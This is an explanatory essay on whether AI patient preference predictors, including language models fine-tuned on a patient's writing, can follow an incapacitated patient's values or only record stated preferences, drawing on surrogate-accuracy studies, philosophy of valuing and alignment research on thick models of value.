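# Whether an AI can track a patient's values or only record stated preferences

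## Deciding for a patient who cannot speak

Patient preference prediction uses software to estimate which treatment a patient would choose if illness or injury had not left them unable to decide. Bioethicists first proposed it as a statistical aid for families and doctors. More recently, some have proposed building it from large language models, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, and training them further on the patient's own writing. These proposals raise the technical and philosophical question of whether such a system can follow what a patient values or can only store what the patient said and extend it to new cases. The difference matters mainly when a patient's words and values disagree, as they may when an old remark is applied to an illness the patient did not have in mind.

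### Capacity, directives and surrogates

Patients have decision-making capacity when they can understand information about a treatment, apply it to their own situation, weigh the options and communicate a choice. Capacity is specific to a decision and a time. Someone with mild dementia may have it for a vaccination but lack it for heart surgery, and someone delirious from an infection may lose it for two days and then recover it. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack capacity at the time of a key medical decision, and that the average for psychiatric inpatients is around 40% to 45%.

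Some patients have left guidance in an advance directive, a document in which people who still have capacity state which treatments they would want or refuse later, or who should decide for them. Advance care planning is the wider process of discussing goals and values with health professionals, whether or not it produces a document. Many people do neither, and existing directives are often too vague for the decision at hand or describe a different situation. A directive that does fit has special standing. Following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, Funer and Hempeler treat writing a directive as an act of deciding, much like signing a consent form, and not only as evidence of what the patient would want.

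If no directive fits the situation, the decision falls to a surrogate, often a relative. The patient may have named one; if not, most US states send clinicians down a fixed list of next of kin, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The usual standard is substituted judgement, which requires the surrogate to decide as the patient would have decided, not as the surrogate prefers. If the patient is comatose and may need dialysis, for example, the surrogate should try to work out what the patient would have said about dialysis in these circumstances. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article on extending prediction to children, divides the standard into a counterfactual question, what the patient would have decided in the present situation with capacity intact, and a normative claim, that the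 right decision is the one that matches the answer. Software can help only with the counterfactual question.

Under the best interests standard, surrogates instead choose what would benefit the patient most, judged by what a reasonable person would prefer in the circumstances. In Funer and Hempeler's ordering, surrogates first follow preferences the patient expressed, then preferences they can presume from the patient's values, past choices and remarks. They turn to best interests only when they have neither. The patient's preferences still matter under the best interests standard because many ethicists treat them as strong evidence of what is good for the patient, as Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*.

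### How well surrogates predict

Substituted judgement requires surrogates to predict what the patient would choose, and researchers have measured how accurate those predictions are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In each study, patients considered hypothetical scenarios in which they could no longer decide, and said whether they would want a treatment such as a ventilator or cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Their surrogates independently predicted the answers. One question was whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stopped after a major stroke and months in a coma on a ventilator, with little prospect of waking. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than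 next of kin.

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question, but that is too low a baseline for judging surrogates, because people often give the same answer. In one US survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said that they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Predicting "no treatment" for everyone in that survey would have been right 75% of the time, without any knowledge of the individuals. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a similar rule. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and refuses it otherwise. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, surrogates who had known the patients for years were no more accurate (78.4%) than this rule (78.5%), which takes no account of who the patient is. Both figures exceed 68% probably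 because these scenarios were easier, with familiar conditions such as coma.

The 2006 review found that discussing treatment preferences beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, describes the literature similarly, reporting that after such talks surrogates mainly become less likely to answer that they do not know. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review in which the median agreement was 71%, includes two small studies with more positive results. One, from 1994, linked prior discussion to markedly higher accuracy in 50 pairs. In the other, a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values. The 1997 result is a reason not to take the failure of ordinary conversations as proof that knowing someone's values does not help.

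The stated preferences used to judge surrogates' accuracy are also not fully reliable. In *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, Kim (2014) puts the reliability of people's own preferences about future medical decisions at only 60% to 80%, and argues that nobody can validate a predictor beyond that limit. Some of the surrogates' errors may therefore come from the patients' own inconsistency.

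People also do not always follow a patient's written instructions. Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues gave 5,965 participants descriptions of seriously ill older patients and asked what the surrogate should choose (reported by HealthDay in *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia*, 2026). When a directive requested life-sustaining treatment, participants recommended it for 66.3% of patients without dementia and 41.0% of those with dementia. Part of that gap may come from participants' own views of life with dementia, which a surrogate using substituted judgement is supposed to set aside.

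### Two proposed predictors

In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) developed the idea behind the 2007 rule into a patient preference predictor (PPP), a statistical model that infers one patient's preference from those of similar people. It would use data from a representative survey of 110 to 130 questions. About 83 cover the respondent's age, education, income, religion, health, experience of hospitals, attitudes to death and valued activities. Six cover general goals, such as prolonging life even at reduced quality. The rest ask for decisions in 10 to 20 scenarios. Each scenario specifies how impaired the patient's thinking is, how burdensome and risky the treatment is, which outcomes might follow, how likely they are and how long they would last.

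Analysts would then estimate how the characteristics correlate with the choices. For example, the model could be given a 57-year-old college-educated woman who is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. It would estimate the probability that she would want treatment. Doctors and surrogates could treat this figure as one item in their discussion, or as a default to follow unless someone has a good reason not to. Patients seem open to the idea. In a survey of 1,169 people by Wendler and colleagues, 78.9% supported using such a tool if an accident left them incapacitated.

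Rid and Wendler claim that the PPP would probably predict better than surrogates and so help doctors treat patients in line with their preferences and values. They had no direct data on its accuracy. They reasoned that if the average person's preferences already predict as well as surrogates do, a prediction that takes individual characteristics into account should do better. The survey asks about values, but the model uses them as correlates. A respondent's religious commitment shifts the odds of a yes, as her region or income does.

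Critics objected that statistics about other people are the wrong kind of basis for a decision about this patient. In answer, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed the personalised version, or P4; Rid and Wendler are among the co-authors. A P4 would be a large language model that developers fine-tune on one person, which means that they continue its training on a small specialised body of text until its output takes on the features of that text. The material could include:

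- emails, blog posts, social media activity, past treatment decisions in health records, and transcripts of conversations with doctors;
- the patient's answers to questions about hypothetical treatments;
- choice experiments, in which the patient makes a series of trade-offs meant to bring out values that he or she could not readily put into words;
- answers from family and friends, probably after the patient has lost capacity.

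Developers could also combine the two approaches by starting from a model trained on population data. They could give medical material more influence by repeating it more often in training than, for example, a shopping history.

Besides the preferred treatment, which the PPP also predicts, a P4 would estimate how the patient would want others to reach the decision (how far to involve the family, for instance), and how certain and strong these preferences are. Earp and colleagues illustrate the benefit with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about tube feeding. A PPP might find that most young women of her background would refuse it, while a P4 trained on her own writing might indicate that she would have wanted it to continue.

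Earp and colleagues' central claim is that a P4's predictions would "more directly reflect each patient's own reasons and values". The data come from the patient by design, but it is a hypothesis that the model would find the "underlying structure" of her preferences and so be able to apply them to situations she never discussed. Earp and colleagues support this hypothesis by analogy with language models that had predicted people's film ratings and survey answers, and with a model fine-tuned on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett that had given convincingly Dennett-like replies to new questions. They grant that it is "no small leap" from film ratings to decisions about life and death. They also say that perhaps the most important advance still to come is a P4 that could cite the statements or behaviour on which it based a prediction, so that families and doctors could check them.

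Neither tool appears to be in routine clinical use in late 2026. Refolo and colleagues, who searched the literature in September 2024, knew of no working prototype for clinical practice. Since then, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* has presented a proof of concept built on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One version uses demographic data, another uses what health records are likely to contain, and a third adds richer information on individual preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6%, about the level of surrogates. Two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier doubted that a P4 was feasible in the near future. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) write that they have not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype of their own design, though other testing has begun, including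 a 2026 trial of a P4 agent.

### Ruth

Ruth, an invented patient, is a 71-year-old retired choir teacher. She has often said "no machines" because she dreads lasting dependence and the loss of her speech, but she never put it in a directive. She now has pneumonia, which has left her too confused to take part in any decision. A few days on a ventilator, which would push air into her lungs through a tube in her windpipe, would probably return her to her former life.

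Her dread is common. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a review, cites a study in which a majority of seriously ill patients rated needing a breathing tube to live, or needing care from others, as equal to or worse than death. Those ratings are about living in such a condition, and Ruth's case depends on whether they also apply to a few days of treatment. During those days she would be unable to speak and would depend on the machine and the nurses. She dreads both, but as permanent conditions.

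The usual order puts a patient's expressed preferences before anything that others might presume from her values, so Ruth's surrogate first has to decide whether "no machines" was a preference about this situation. If it was, Ruth should not have the ventilator. If she never meant it to cover a short and probably successful treatment, the surrogate has no expressed preference to follow, and Ruth's values may well favour using the ventilator.

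The predictors do not remove the problem. One of the six goals in the survey for the PPP is to limit care to less invasive and less burdensome treatment, explained as "no dependence on machines". Ruth would very likely have ticked it, and the tick would be as ambiguous as the remark. The 2007 rule predicts that she wants the ventilator, since she has far more than a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. That may be right, but the rule would make the same prediction for anyone with her prognosis. The proposal does not establish whether a P4 trained on her messages would repeat the phrase she used so often, or connect it with whatever else she wrote about speech and independence and predict the opposite.

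Ruth might also have meant exactly what she said. Some people find even a short time on a machine intolerable, and if she is one of them, a doctor who explained her words away would wrong her. So it is not enough for a system to overrule "no machines" whenever the prognosis is good. If her words may conflict with her values, what would a system have to do, beyond repeating those words, to follow her values?

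## How values differ from preferences

To follow Ruth's values, a system would need more than a list of what she said she wanted. How much more depends on how values differ from preferences, which philosophers and economists have long disagreed about. AI researchers have recently joined the dispute because the dominant methods for aligning AI systems with people rely on preferences.

### From stated preferences to value judgements

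Daniel, also an invented patient, is 60 and has failing kidneys. On a hospital form, he ticks a box saying he would refuse dialysis, a treatment in which a machine cleans the blood. This is a stated preference, what a person says they would choose between given options. A year later his kidneys fail, and he comes to the clinic for every dialysis session. An observer would now say he has a revealed preference for dialysis, meaning one inferred from what he chose. The inference could be wrong, since Daniel may come only because his wife drives him there and he cannot face an argument.

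An informed preference is the one a person would have if they understood the relevant facts. When Daniel filled in the form, he thought dialysis would mean living in hospital. If someone had told him he could have it at home overnight, he would have ticked the other box. His informed preference was therefore for dialysis all along, although he had said and done nothing to show it.

People on dialysis usually have to limit how much they drink, and Daniel is thirsty for most of the day. He strongly desires water but prefers to keep to the limit. A preference ranks options against each other, whereas a desire can be a pull towards one thing, which a person may feel without acting on it. The word "desire" covers a wide range of states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists wanting water, craving gin and having world conquest as one's goal, and reports controversy over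 whether these are the same state of mind.

Daniel puts up with the thirst so that he can keep looking after his disabled brother. Caring for his brother is a value, meaning that he treats it as worth caring about and as a reason for his choices across many situations. It explains why he prefers the home machine to the clinic and why he once turned down a job in another city. It would also help someone guess what he would say about an operation he hasn't yet been offered. His preference for the home machine would be little help with that on its own.

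If Daniel says that his brother's care matters more than his own comfort, he is making a value judgement, a judgement that something is good, bad or more important than something else. Values and value judgements usually go together, but not always. People value things they have never put into words. They can also sincerely judge that exercise is important while it plays no part in what they do or feel. A questionnaire collects judgements, so it can miss unspoken values and record judgements that don't reflect what the person values.

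### What valuing involves

Daniel's thirst conflicts with his concern for his brother. Most people would say that the concern represents him in a way the thirst does not, and philosophers have tried to explain why.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argues that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as water. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt gave most weight to second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one they act on. His unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. A "wanton" addict has no such volition because, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains, he never forms a view about which of his desires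 should prevail. Two dialysis patients who both drink too much may differ in the same way, one ashamed of it and the other indifferent, though their medical records would look identical.

Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are only more desires. If merely having a desire does not show where a person stands, it is hard to see why having a desire about that desire would, and the same doubt applies to third-order desires and beyond. In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson instead separates what people value from what moves them. A person's valuation system combines with beliefs about the facts to produce judgements about what would be best to do, all things considered. The motivational system is whatever moves the person to act. The two overlap a good deal, but a squash player who has just lost badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racket without seeing anything good in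 doing so. Ruth, confused by her pneumonia, may keep pulling off her oxygen mask. On Watson's account this need not reflect anything she values, though a method that infers preferences from behaviour could count it as a refusal.

Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, replies that Watson must explain why values should have authority over desires. Unless people can give reasons for holding their values, she argues, he has only moved the regress from desires to values. This is a serious problem for a theory of rational action but less of one for a surrogate, because substituted judgement requires deciding as Ruth would have decided, whether or not she could have defended her values.

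Another worry about Watson's view is that it makes valuing too intellectual. Samuel Scheffler's *Valuing* (2010) treats valuing as a complex of attitudes. Someone who values a thing believes that it is good or worthwhile, is liable to feel various emotions about it, regards those emotions as appropriate, and tends to treat facts about it as reasons for action. The belief alone is not enough. Ruth may think chamber music is as worthwhile as choral singing and still not value it, because she does not miss it when it is gone and never arranges her week around it. If Scheffler is right, the evidence of what she values includes what she grieved over and made time for, some of which she may never have expressed in a statement or a choice between options.

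Ronald Dworkin and Agnieszka Jaworska both asked how valuing something differs from merely liking it. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin distinguished experiential interests from critical ones. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying a meal or avoiding pain at the dentist's. Critical interests concern what makes a life good in the person's own judgement, such as being close to one's children. A sore throat from a breathing tube would set back Ruth's experiential interests for a few days, while never speaking to her former pupils again would set back a critical interest. Dworkin tied critical interests to a person's sense of their life as a whole.

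Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), argued that people with dementia can often still value things, because valuing does not require an overview of one's whole life. On her account, valuing differs from desiring in that people think they would be making a mistake if they stopped caring about what they value, and they tend to measure their own worth by it. Someone fond of ice cream can imagine losing the taste for it without regret, but a devoted father cannot think of ceasing to care about his children in that way.

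Jaworska's contrast suggests that someone could have asked Ruth, while she was well, whether she would take a pill to remove her dread of machines, and whether she would take another to remove her attachment to speech and song. If she would gladly take the first but be appalled by the second, she suffers from the dread and values the attachment. If she would refuse both, "no machines" may express a value in its own right.

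### The same choice for different reasons

A preference differs from the value behind it, so two patients can share one and not the other. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, describe Alice, who has advanced cancer and only months to live. She wants to be at her granddaughter's birth, which is about six months away. An algorithm recommends palliative care, which would aim to keep her comfortable rather than prolong her life, but her doctor thinks chemotherapy suits her better. The algorithm is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year, and it does not take the birth into account.

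Suppose Ben has the same cancer as Alice and also wants chemotherapy, because he believes people should hold on to life for as long as possible. On a form asking about chemotherapy, he and Alice would tick the same box. If their tumours turned out to be more aggressive, and chemotherapy would give each of them only two extra months, Ben would still want it, but Alice, who would die before the birth either way, may well prefer to spend the time in comfort. A system that had stored only their ticks would have no basis for treating them differently.

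Alice's change of mind also shows how one value can lead to opposite preferences. She cares about the birth throughout, but her preference changes with whether chemotherapy can get her there. Muralidharan and colleagues add that her preference may depend on how bad the side effects are. She might accept moderate discomfort for the birth but find severe pain intolerable and choose palliative care. The statement "Alice wants chemotherapy" therefore omits the conditions under which it is true.

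In the same paper's second example, Hal and Sal have the same illness and three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each six more months, with a great deal of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and is not waiting for anything, whereas Sal's daughter will give birth in six months. The treatment would plausibly benefit Sal and harm Hal, although the medical outcome is identical.

Ruth's fear of losing her speech for good would be a strong reason against a permanent breathing tube in the neck if she could not speak with it. The same fear is also a reason for a few days on a ventilator, if that is her best chance of talking and singing again. Her words, "no machines", count against both treatments.

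### What preferences leave out

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values, but researchers have mostly worked with preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment, drawn from work citing four influential papers. They found that most of the 94 never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The sample ends in 2024 and leans towards heavily cited work, so it represents the mainstream of the field better than its newest proposals.

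Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that treating values as preferences loses information. Mathematically, a preference is only an ordering of two options. The ordering is the same whether a person is disposed to choose one option, likes it more, or has made a considered judgement in its favour. They therefore call preference a "thin" concept, one that conveys that an option is better but not how. Concepts such as health, beauty or humour are "thick", because they both describe and evaluate. Calling a treatment degrading, for instance, condemns it and describes what is wrong with it.

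They then argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. Someone faced with a new option works out what to prefer by considering what matters to them about it. A model containing only the resulting preferences is therefore unlikely to extend them to new options in ways the person would endorse. Ruth's case poses this problem because her survey tick and repeated phrase are results of her reasoning, which she may never have applied to a few days on a ventilator.

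Many systems represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives every option a number, with higher numbers for the options the person prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be compared on a common scale. Their example is a choice between facing a severe risk of poverty in a democracy and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without regarding the two as equally good, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap.

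Gaps may sound like indecision between equals, but philosophers have a test that separates the two. Suppose that Ruth had once had cancer of the larynx. An operation (A) would have destroyed her natural voice and given her the better chance of survival. Radiotherapy (B) would have spared her voice at a greater risk of death. She could not say which was better. Now improve the operation slightly, adding one percentage point to her chance of survival, and call the result A+. She prefers A+ to A, of course, but she still cannot rank A+ against B. No utility function u can represent this:

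- She prefers neither A nor B, so u(A) = u(B).
- She prefers A+ to A, so u(A+) > u(A).
- Then u(A+) > u(B), which would mean that she prefers A+ to B, and she does not.

Ruth would have had to choose in the end, but her choice might not have revealed a ranking, because people can choose by an act of will or by tossing a coin without having found one option better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people's preferences turned out to be incomplete. Nobody has shown how often this happens in decisions about life support. If it is common, a predictor that always names a preferred treatment will sometimes report a preference that the patient would not have had.

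They propose instead modelling human decisions in three stages. The person first evaluates the options separately under each relevant concept, such as independence, survival or bodily comfort. The person then commensurates, weighing these evaluations against each other as far as the context allows and perhaps leaving some options unranked, and finally decides. This model would keep Ruth's concern for her speech distinct from her wish to survive, whereas a utility function would give only a total.

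### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops this critique into a proposal for "thick models of value", structured representations that have to meet some standard of what counts as a value, without settling which values people should hold. The paper compares them to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say. A model might, for example, accept only criteria that a person regards as part of living well, or require that a value has guided real choices. It might also record when the person sees one value as an improvement on another.

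The proposal argues against using bare preferences, which mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. It also argues against what Edelman and colleagues call "values-as-text", which means writing down principles in ordinary language and leaving a language model to interpret them. Plain text gives no way to tell a slogan from the concern behind it. If a language model's instructions included the slogan "No machines", the model would have to work out what it covered in each new situation, and might not do so consistently.

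*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) offers the most concrete format for recording values. Klingefjord and colleagues build on the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend may look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the wish for quiet reflects something the person cherishes. The researchers therefore have a chatbot interview people about real choices and ask what they paid attention to. They drop the merely instrumental criteria and put the rest on a "values card" with a title and a short summary. A single word such as "honesty" becomes several cards, because one person who tries to be honest attends to the strength of the evidence and another to whether their words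 feel true to themselves.

If Ruth had given such an interview, her card might have carried the title "Keeping my voice" and applied to decisions about serious illness. It would list what she attends to:

- whether she will be able to speak and sing again afterwards;
- whether the people around her can find out what she wants in the meantime;
- whether her dependence on others has an end.

The card would not mention the tube if it troubled her only as a sign of these things. A fuller thick model would also store how her concerns relate to each other. Edelman and colleagues complain that preference orderings cannot represent links such as "because", "as part of" and "in order to". Ruth might value speech as part of her friendships, and accept help in order to get back to them. Given the facts of her pneumonia, a system could check a few days on a ventilator against each point on the card.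 It could find that this option does well on the first and third points and badly on the second, which the staff could improve with a letter board.

Klingefjord and colleagues also record which values people consider wiser than others in a given context. One value is wiser than another for a person if, once they have learned to choose by it, they no longer need the other, perhaps because it clarifies what was important about the other. For Ruth, "no dependence without an end" might be wiser than "no machines", but she would have to judge that herself, because a system that decided it for her would be replacing her view with its own.

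The evidence for the format is encouraging but limited. In a trial, 500 Americans discussed how a chatbot should answer divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. This figure does not measure whether a card predicts what its owner would choose in hospital. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, and their favourable account of the trial is not independent, because they include all three researchers who ran it.

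Two further difficulties arise when the subject is a patient. First, a card still needs interpretation. "Whether her dependence has an end" leaves less room for it than "independence", but someone still has to judge whether a 70% chance of full recovery counts as an end. Second, the filter could remove too much. Edelman and colleagues want models to separate values from mere tastes and other passing signals, which makes sense for stopping an app from treating compulsive scrolling as friendship. But if Ruth meant "no machines" literally, a model that discarded her aversion because it was not a value would lose the one fact that should decide the matter.

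### The case for preferences

Economists rely on preferences in their daily work, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman has defended an account of preferences to which the criticisms so far do not obviously apply. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024), he argues that economists treat a preference as a total ranking of alternatives, meaning one that reflects everything the person considers relevant about the alternatives as they understand them. In the standard economic model, only beliefs, constraints and preferences determine choice, so a moral commitment can affect what someone chooses only by affecting the ranking. The complaint that Alice's preference leaves out her love for her family is therefore about a partial evaluation, such as a ranking by comfort alone, and not about a preference in this sense.

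Hausman also points out that total preferences cannot range over simple options such as one or two scoops of ice cream, because which Jack prefers depends on whether he has just had a large dinner. Strictly speaking, total preferences rank complete states of the world. A defender of preferences can therefore argue that Alice and Ben seemed to share a preference while differing in their values only because the form described the options so crudely. When the options are fully described, their preferences differ. Ben prefers two more months of illness to an earlier, more comfortable death, while Alice prefers the earlier death unless the birth falls within those two months.

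A complete set of conditional preferences would give the option a patient would prefer in every possible combination of circumstances. It would show that Alice's wish for chemotherapy rises and falls with her chance of seeing the birth. It would distinguish Frankfurt's addicts, since only the unwilling one would choose a pill that took away his craving. It could even accommodate incommensurable values, if some entries could record that the patient has no preference but is not indifferent. Two patients with identical sets would choose alike in every possible situation, which raises the question of what difference between their values could remain and why a doctor should care about it. Substituted judgement requires the decision the patient would have made, and the set contains that decision. On this view, a statement about Ruth's values just describes patterns in her preferences.

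The argument is good, and the examples of Alice, Ben and Ruth do not refute it. They show that a few coarse preferences are a poor guide to values, but leave open whether a complete set would be too.

### Whether anyone could collect the full set

Suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts could affect whether Ruth would want a particular treatment, such as whether she will speak again or whether her closest friend is still alive. These facts can combine in 1,048,576 ways. Asking her about each combination, at one question a minute, would take about two years without sleep. And nobody knows in advance which 20 facts to ask about. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that, for software that takes patients' preferences as an input, a form long enough to capture every nuance would be unusable, while a standard form would miss what is particular to the patient. A form could easily overlook a grandchild's birth,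 and its answers can go out of date. In their example, a patient does not want six more months of suffering until, at the last moment, her daughter discovers that she is pregnant.

A statistical model can estimate a person's answers to unasked questions from a sample of their answers, and choice models do something like this. But the estimate depends on assumptions about which features of a situation matter and how they combine. Edelman and colleagues argue that choosing the questions already requires an understanding of values. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to ask about conflicts such as the one between telling the truth and being kind, and only someone who already has the concept of integrity would know to ask about these conflicts. A defender of preferences can accept this and say that values are a useful way of summarising preferences. The two sides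 then disagree much less in practice, because both agree that a system needs the summary to handle cases it has not seen.

A deeper problem is that a patient may never have formed many of the preferences in the set. Erik Angner's *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) rejects Hausman's account, partly because Angner read it as saying that people arrive at their preferences through an enormous amount of weighing and comparing. Hausman replies that people don't do this, because no one can. Complete and consistent preferences are an idealisation that works well enough when the alternatives are few and the context is narrow, as when someone is choosing a car, but critical illness seldom meets those conditions. Ruth may never have formed a preference about short-term ventilation for pneumonia, in which case no method of collecting preferences could find one. What she would have decided then depends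 on how she would have reasoned about it, and her values would have guided that reasoning.

The other doubt is whether the set, if someone collected it, would contain the patient's reasons. The reasons would not be entries in the set, though a person who studied the entries closely could probably infer that Alice cares about the birth, much as an astronomer can infer a law of gravity from a long enough table of planetary positions. Hausman himself allows that the economist's concept of preference is poorly suited to understanding how people deliberate. He also stresses that "total" does not mean well considered, so an entry may rest on a whim or a mistake. Ruth might refuse a ventilator in one entry because she believes that everyone who goes on one loses their voice. The set might contain another entry for the case in which she knows the truth, but nothing in the ordering identifies it as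 the one to follow. Choosing it relies on the idea of an informed preference, and Edelman and colleagues point out that the preferences themselves do not settle what counts as being fully informed.

Muralidharan and colleagues think that reasons matter even when a recommendation is correct. They imagine a doctor who tells a patient that he has known her for thirty years, knows what she cares about, and has picked the best option for her. Although he is right and she has good grounds for believing him, they find this objectionably authoritarian because he has given her nothing to help her think the decision through for herself. They sketch a hypothetical system, "Justifiable AI", in which a second program states the value commitments that would make a recommendation right. In Alice's case, it might report that chemotherapy is not worthwhile because it would add only six months and lower her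 quality of life. Alice could see that this leaves out the birth and reject the recommendation. The system could start from a rough idea of her values, without a full list of her preferences.

Ruth cannot respond in this way. If a system gave her surrogate only the prediction that she would refuse the ventilator, the surrogate could do little except trust it or ignore it. If the system also gave the assumption behind the prediction, that she dreaded any time on a machine, however short, the surrogate might remember something that confirmed or contradicted that assumption.

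## Recording, predicting and tracking

An assumption such as "she dreaded any time on a machine" helps Ruth's surrogate only if it reflects Ruth. A system could produce that sentence by repeating her own phrase, by generalising from women like her, or by working out what she cared about. The sentence would look the same each time, so the difference must be in how it depends on her.

### How an answer can depend on a patient

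Recording means storing what a patient said or chose and returning it when a matching case arises. An advance directive is a record, and so is a database that returns "no machines" whenever a doctor asks about a ventilator. An accurate record can still mislead, because someone has to decide which cases match.

Predicting means estimating a choice that nobody has observed. Predictions are judged by their accuracy, the share that match what the patients would choose, and any accurate method is acceptable. The 2007 rule about a 1% chance of recovery is one such method.

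Tracking is more demanding. The term comes from Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a text abridged from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*. Nozick asked what a true belief needs in order to count as knowledge. On his account, a person knows something when:

1. it is true;
2. the person believes it;
3. had it been false, the person would not have believed it;
4. were it true, the person would believe it.

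The last two conditions concern situations that did not arise but easily could have. Nozick shows what condition 4 adds to the first two with an example from Gilbert Harman, in which newspapers correctly report a dictator's death and then all falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and still believes that the dictator is dead. He does not know it, because he would have stopped believing it if he had seen a later edition. Nozick says that a belief tracks the truth when conditions 3 and 4 both hold.

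Nozick was writing about people's beliefs, so applying his conditions to software that answers questions about patients is an adaptation. The fact to be tracked becomes the decision that the patient's values support in her situation, correctly understood. A tool's answer tracks her values if:

- it matches the decision her values support;
- had her values favoured a different decision, the tool would most probably not have given this answer;
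- had other things changed while her values stayed the same, the tool would most probably still have given the right answer.

The "other things" include the wording of the doctor's question and the medical facts. If Ruth's chance of recovery fell sharply, her values might favour refusing the ventilator, and a tool that tracked them would change its answer accordingly.

There could be two versions of Ruth, both of whom have often said "no machines". One dreads only lasting dependence and silence, while the other cannot bear a tube in her throat even for an hour. A tool that returns the phrase will answer "refuse" for both, which is wrong for the first woman, and the 2007 rule will answer "accept" for both, which is wrong for the second. Neither tool tracks Ruth's values, because each would give the same answer whichever version she was. To track them, a tool would need evidence that differs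 between the two women, such as what each wrote to a friend after an earlier operation. Without such evidence, the best output would be that the data do not settle the question.

A record can still be sensitive to a patient's values in the situations it covers. Suppose Ruth had written a directive about short-term ventilation. If her values had been different, she would have written a different directive, and a tool that returned it would have given a different answer. The record fails in situations the directive does not describe. Group statistics give an answer for almost any situation, but it is the same answer for everyone in the group.

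Using the patient's own data, the feature of the P4 that its proponents emphasise, is also not enough for tracking. Nozick describes a man floating in a tank whose operators stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is floating in a tank. His being there helps to cause the belief, but he does not know that he is in a tank, because the operators could have given him any belief they liked. A model trained on Ruth's emails would be similar if its developers had set it to favour treatment whatever the emails contained. Her emails would have affected how the answer was phrased but not whether it favoured treatment.

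### Two tools with the same accuracy

A tool's accuracy alone does not show whether it responds to the individual patient. In an invented example, 100 patients have the same illness and similar backgrounds, and 80 would refuse a treatment while 20 would accept it. Tool A always predicts refusal. Tool B predicts correctly for 80% of each group, so both tools are right about 80 of the 100 patients.

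| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 80 who would refuse | 80 | 64 |
| Right about the 20 who would accept | 0 | 16 |
| Right in total | 80 | 80 |

The two tools have the same overall accuracy, but for patients who would accept the treatment, Tool A is never correct and Tool B is correct 80% of the time. A study that reported only overall accuracy would not show this difference.

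A doctor can also learn more from Tool B than from Tool A. Before using either, the doctor knows that a patient from this group has an 80% chance of wanting to refuse. Tool A's prediction doesn't change that figure. Tool B predicts refusal for 68 patients, of whom 64 would refuse, so a prediction of refusal raises the probability to 94%. It predicts acceptance for 32 patients, of whom 16 would accept, so a prediction of acceptance raises the probability of acceptance from 20% to 50%.

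That figure is only 50%, even though Tool B is right about 80% of each group, because refusers outnumber accepters four to one. A 20% error rate among refusers therefore produces as many false "accepts" as true ones. Tool B would withhold wanted treatment from 4 people, compared with 20 for Tool A, but it would also impose unwanted treatment on 16 people, compared with none for Tool A. Whether Tool B is better depends on which error is worse. Its clearest advantage is that it identifies 32 patients whose wishes deserve a closer look.

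Tool B might still not track anyone's values. If most of the accepters come from one region, the tool could be predicting from region alone. Its answers would then vary between patients, but it would give a woman from that region the same answer even if she cared more about comfort than survival. Success in both groups is therefore evidence of tracking, but not proof. A more direct test would be to change the evidence of a patient's values, hold her region and everything else constant, and see whether the answer changes.

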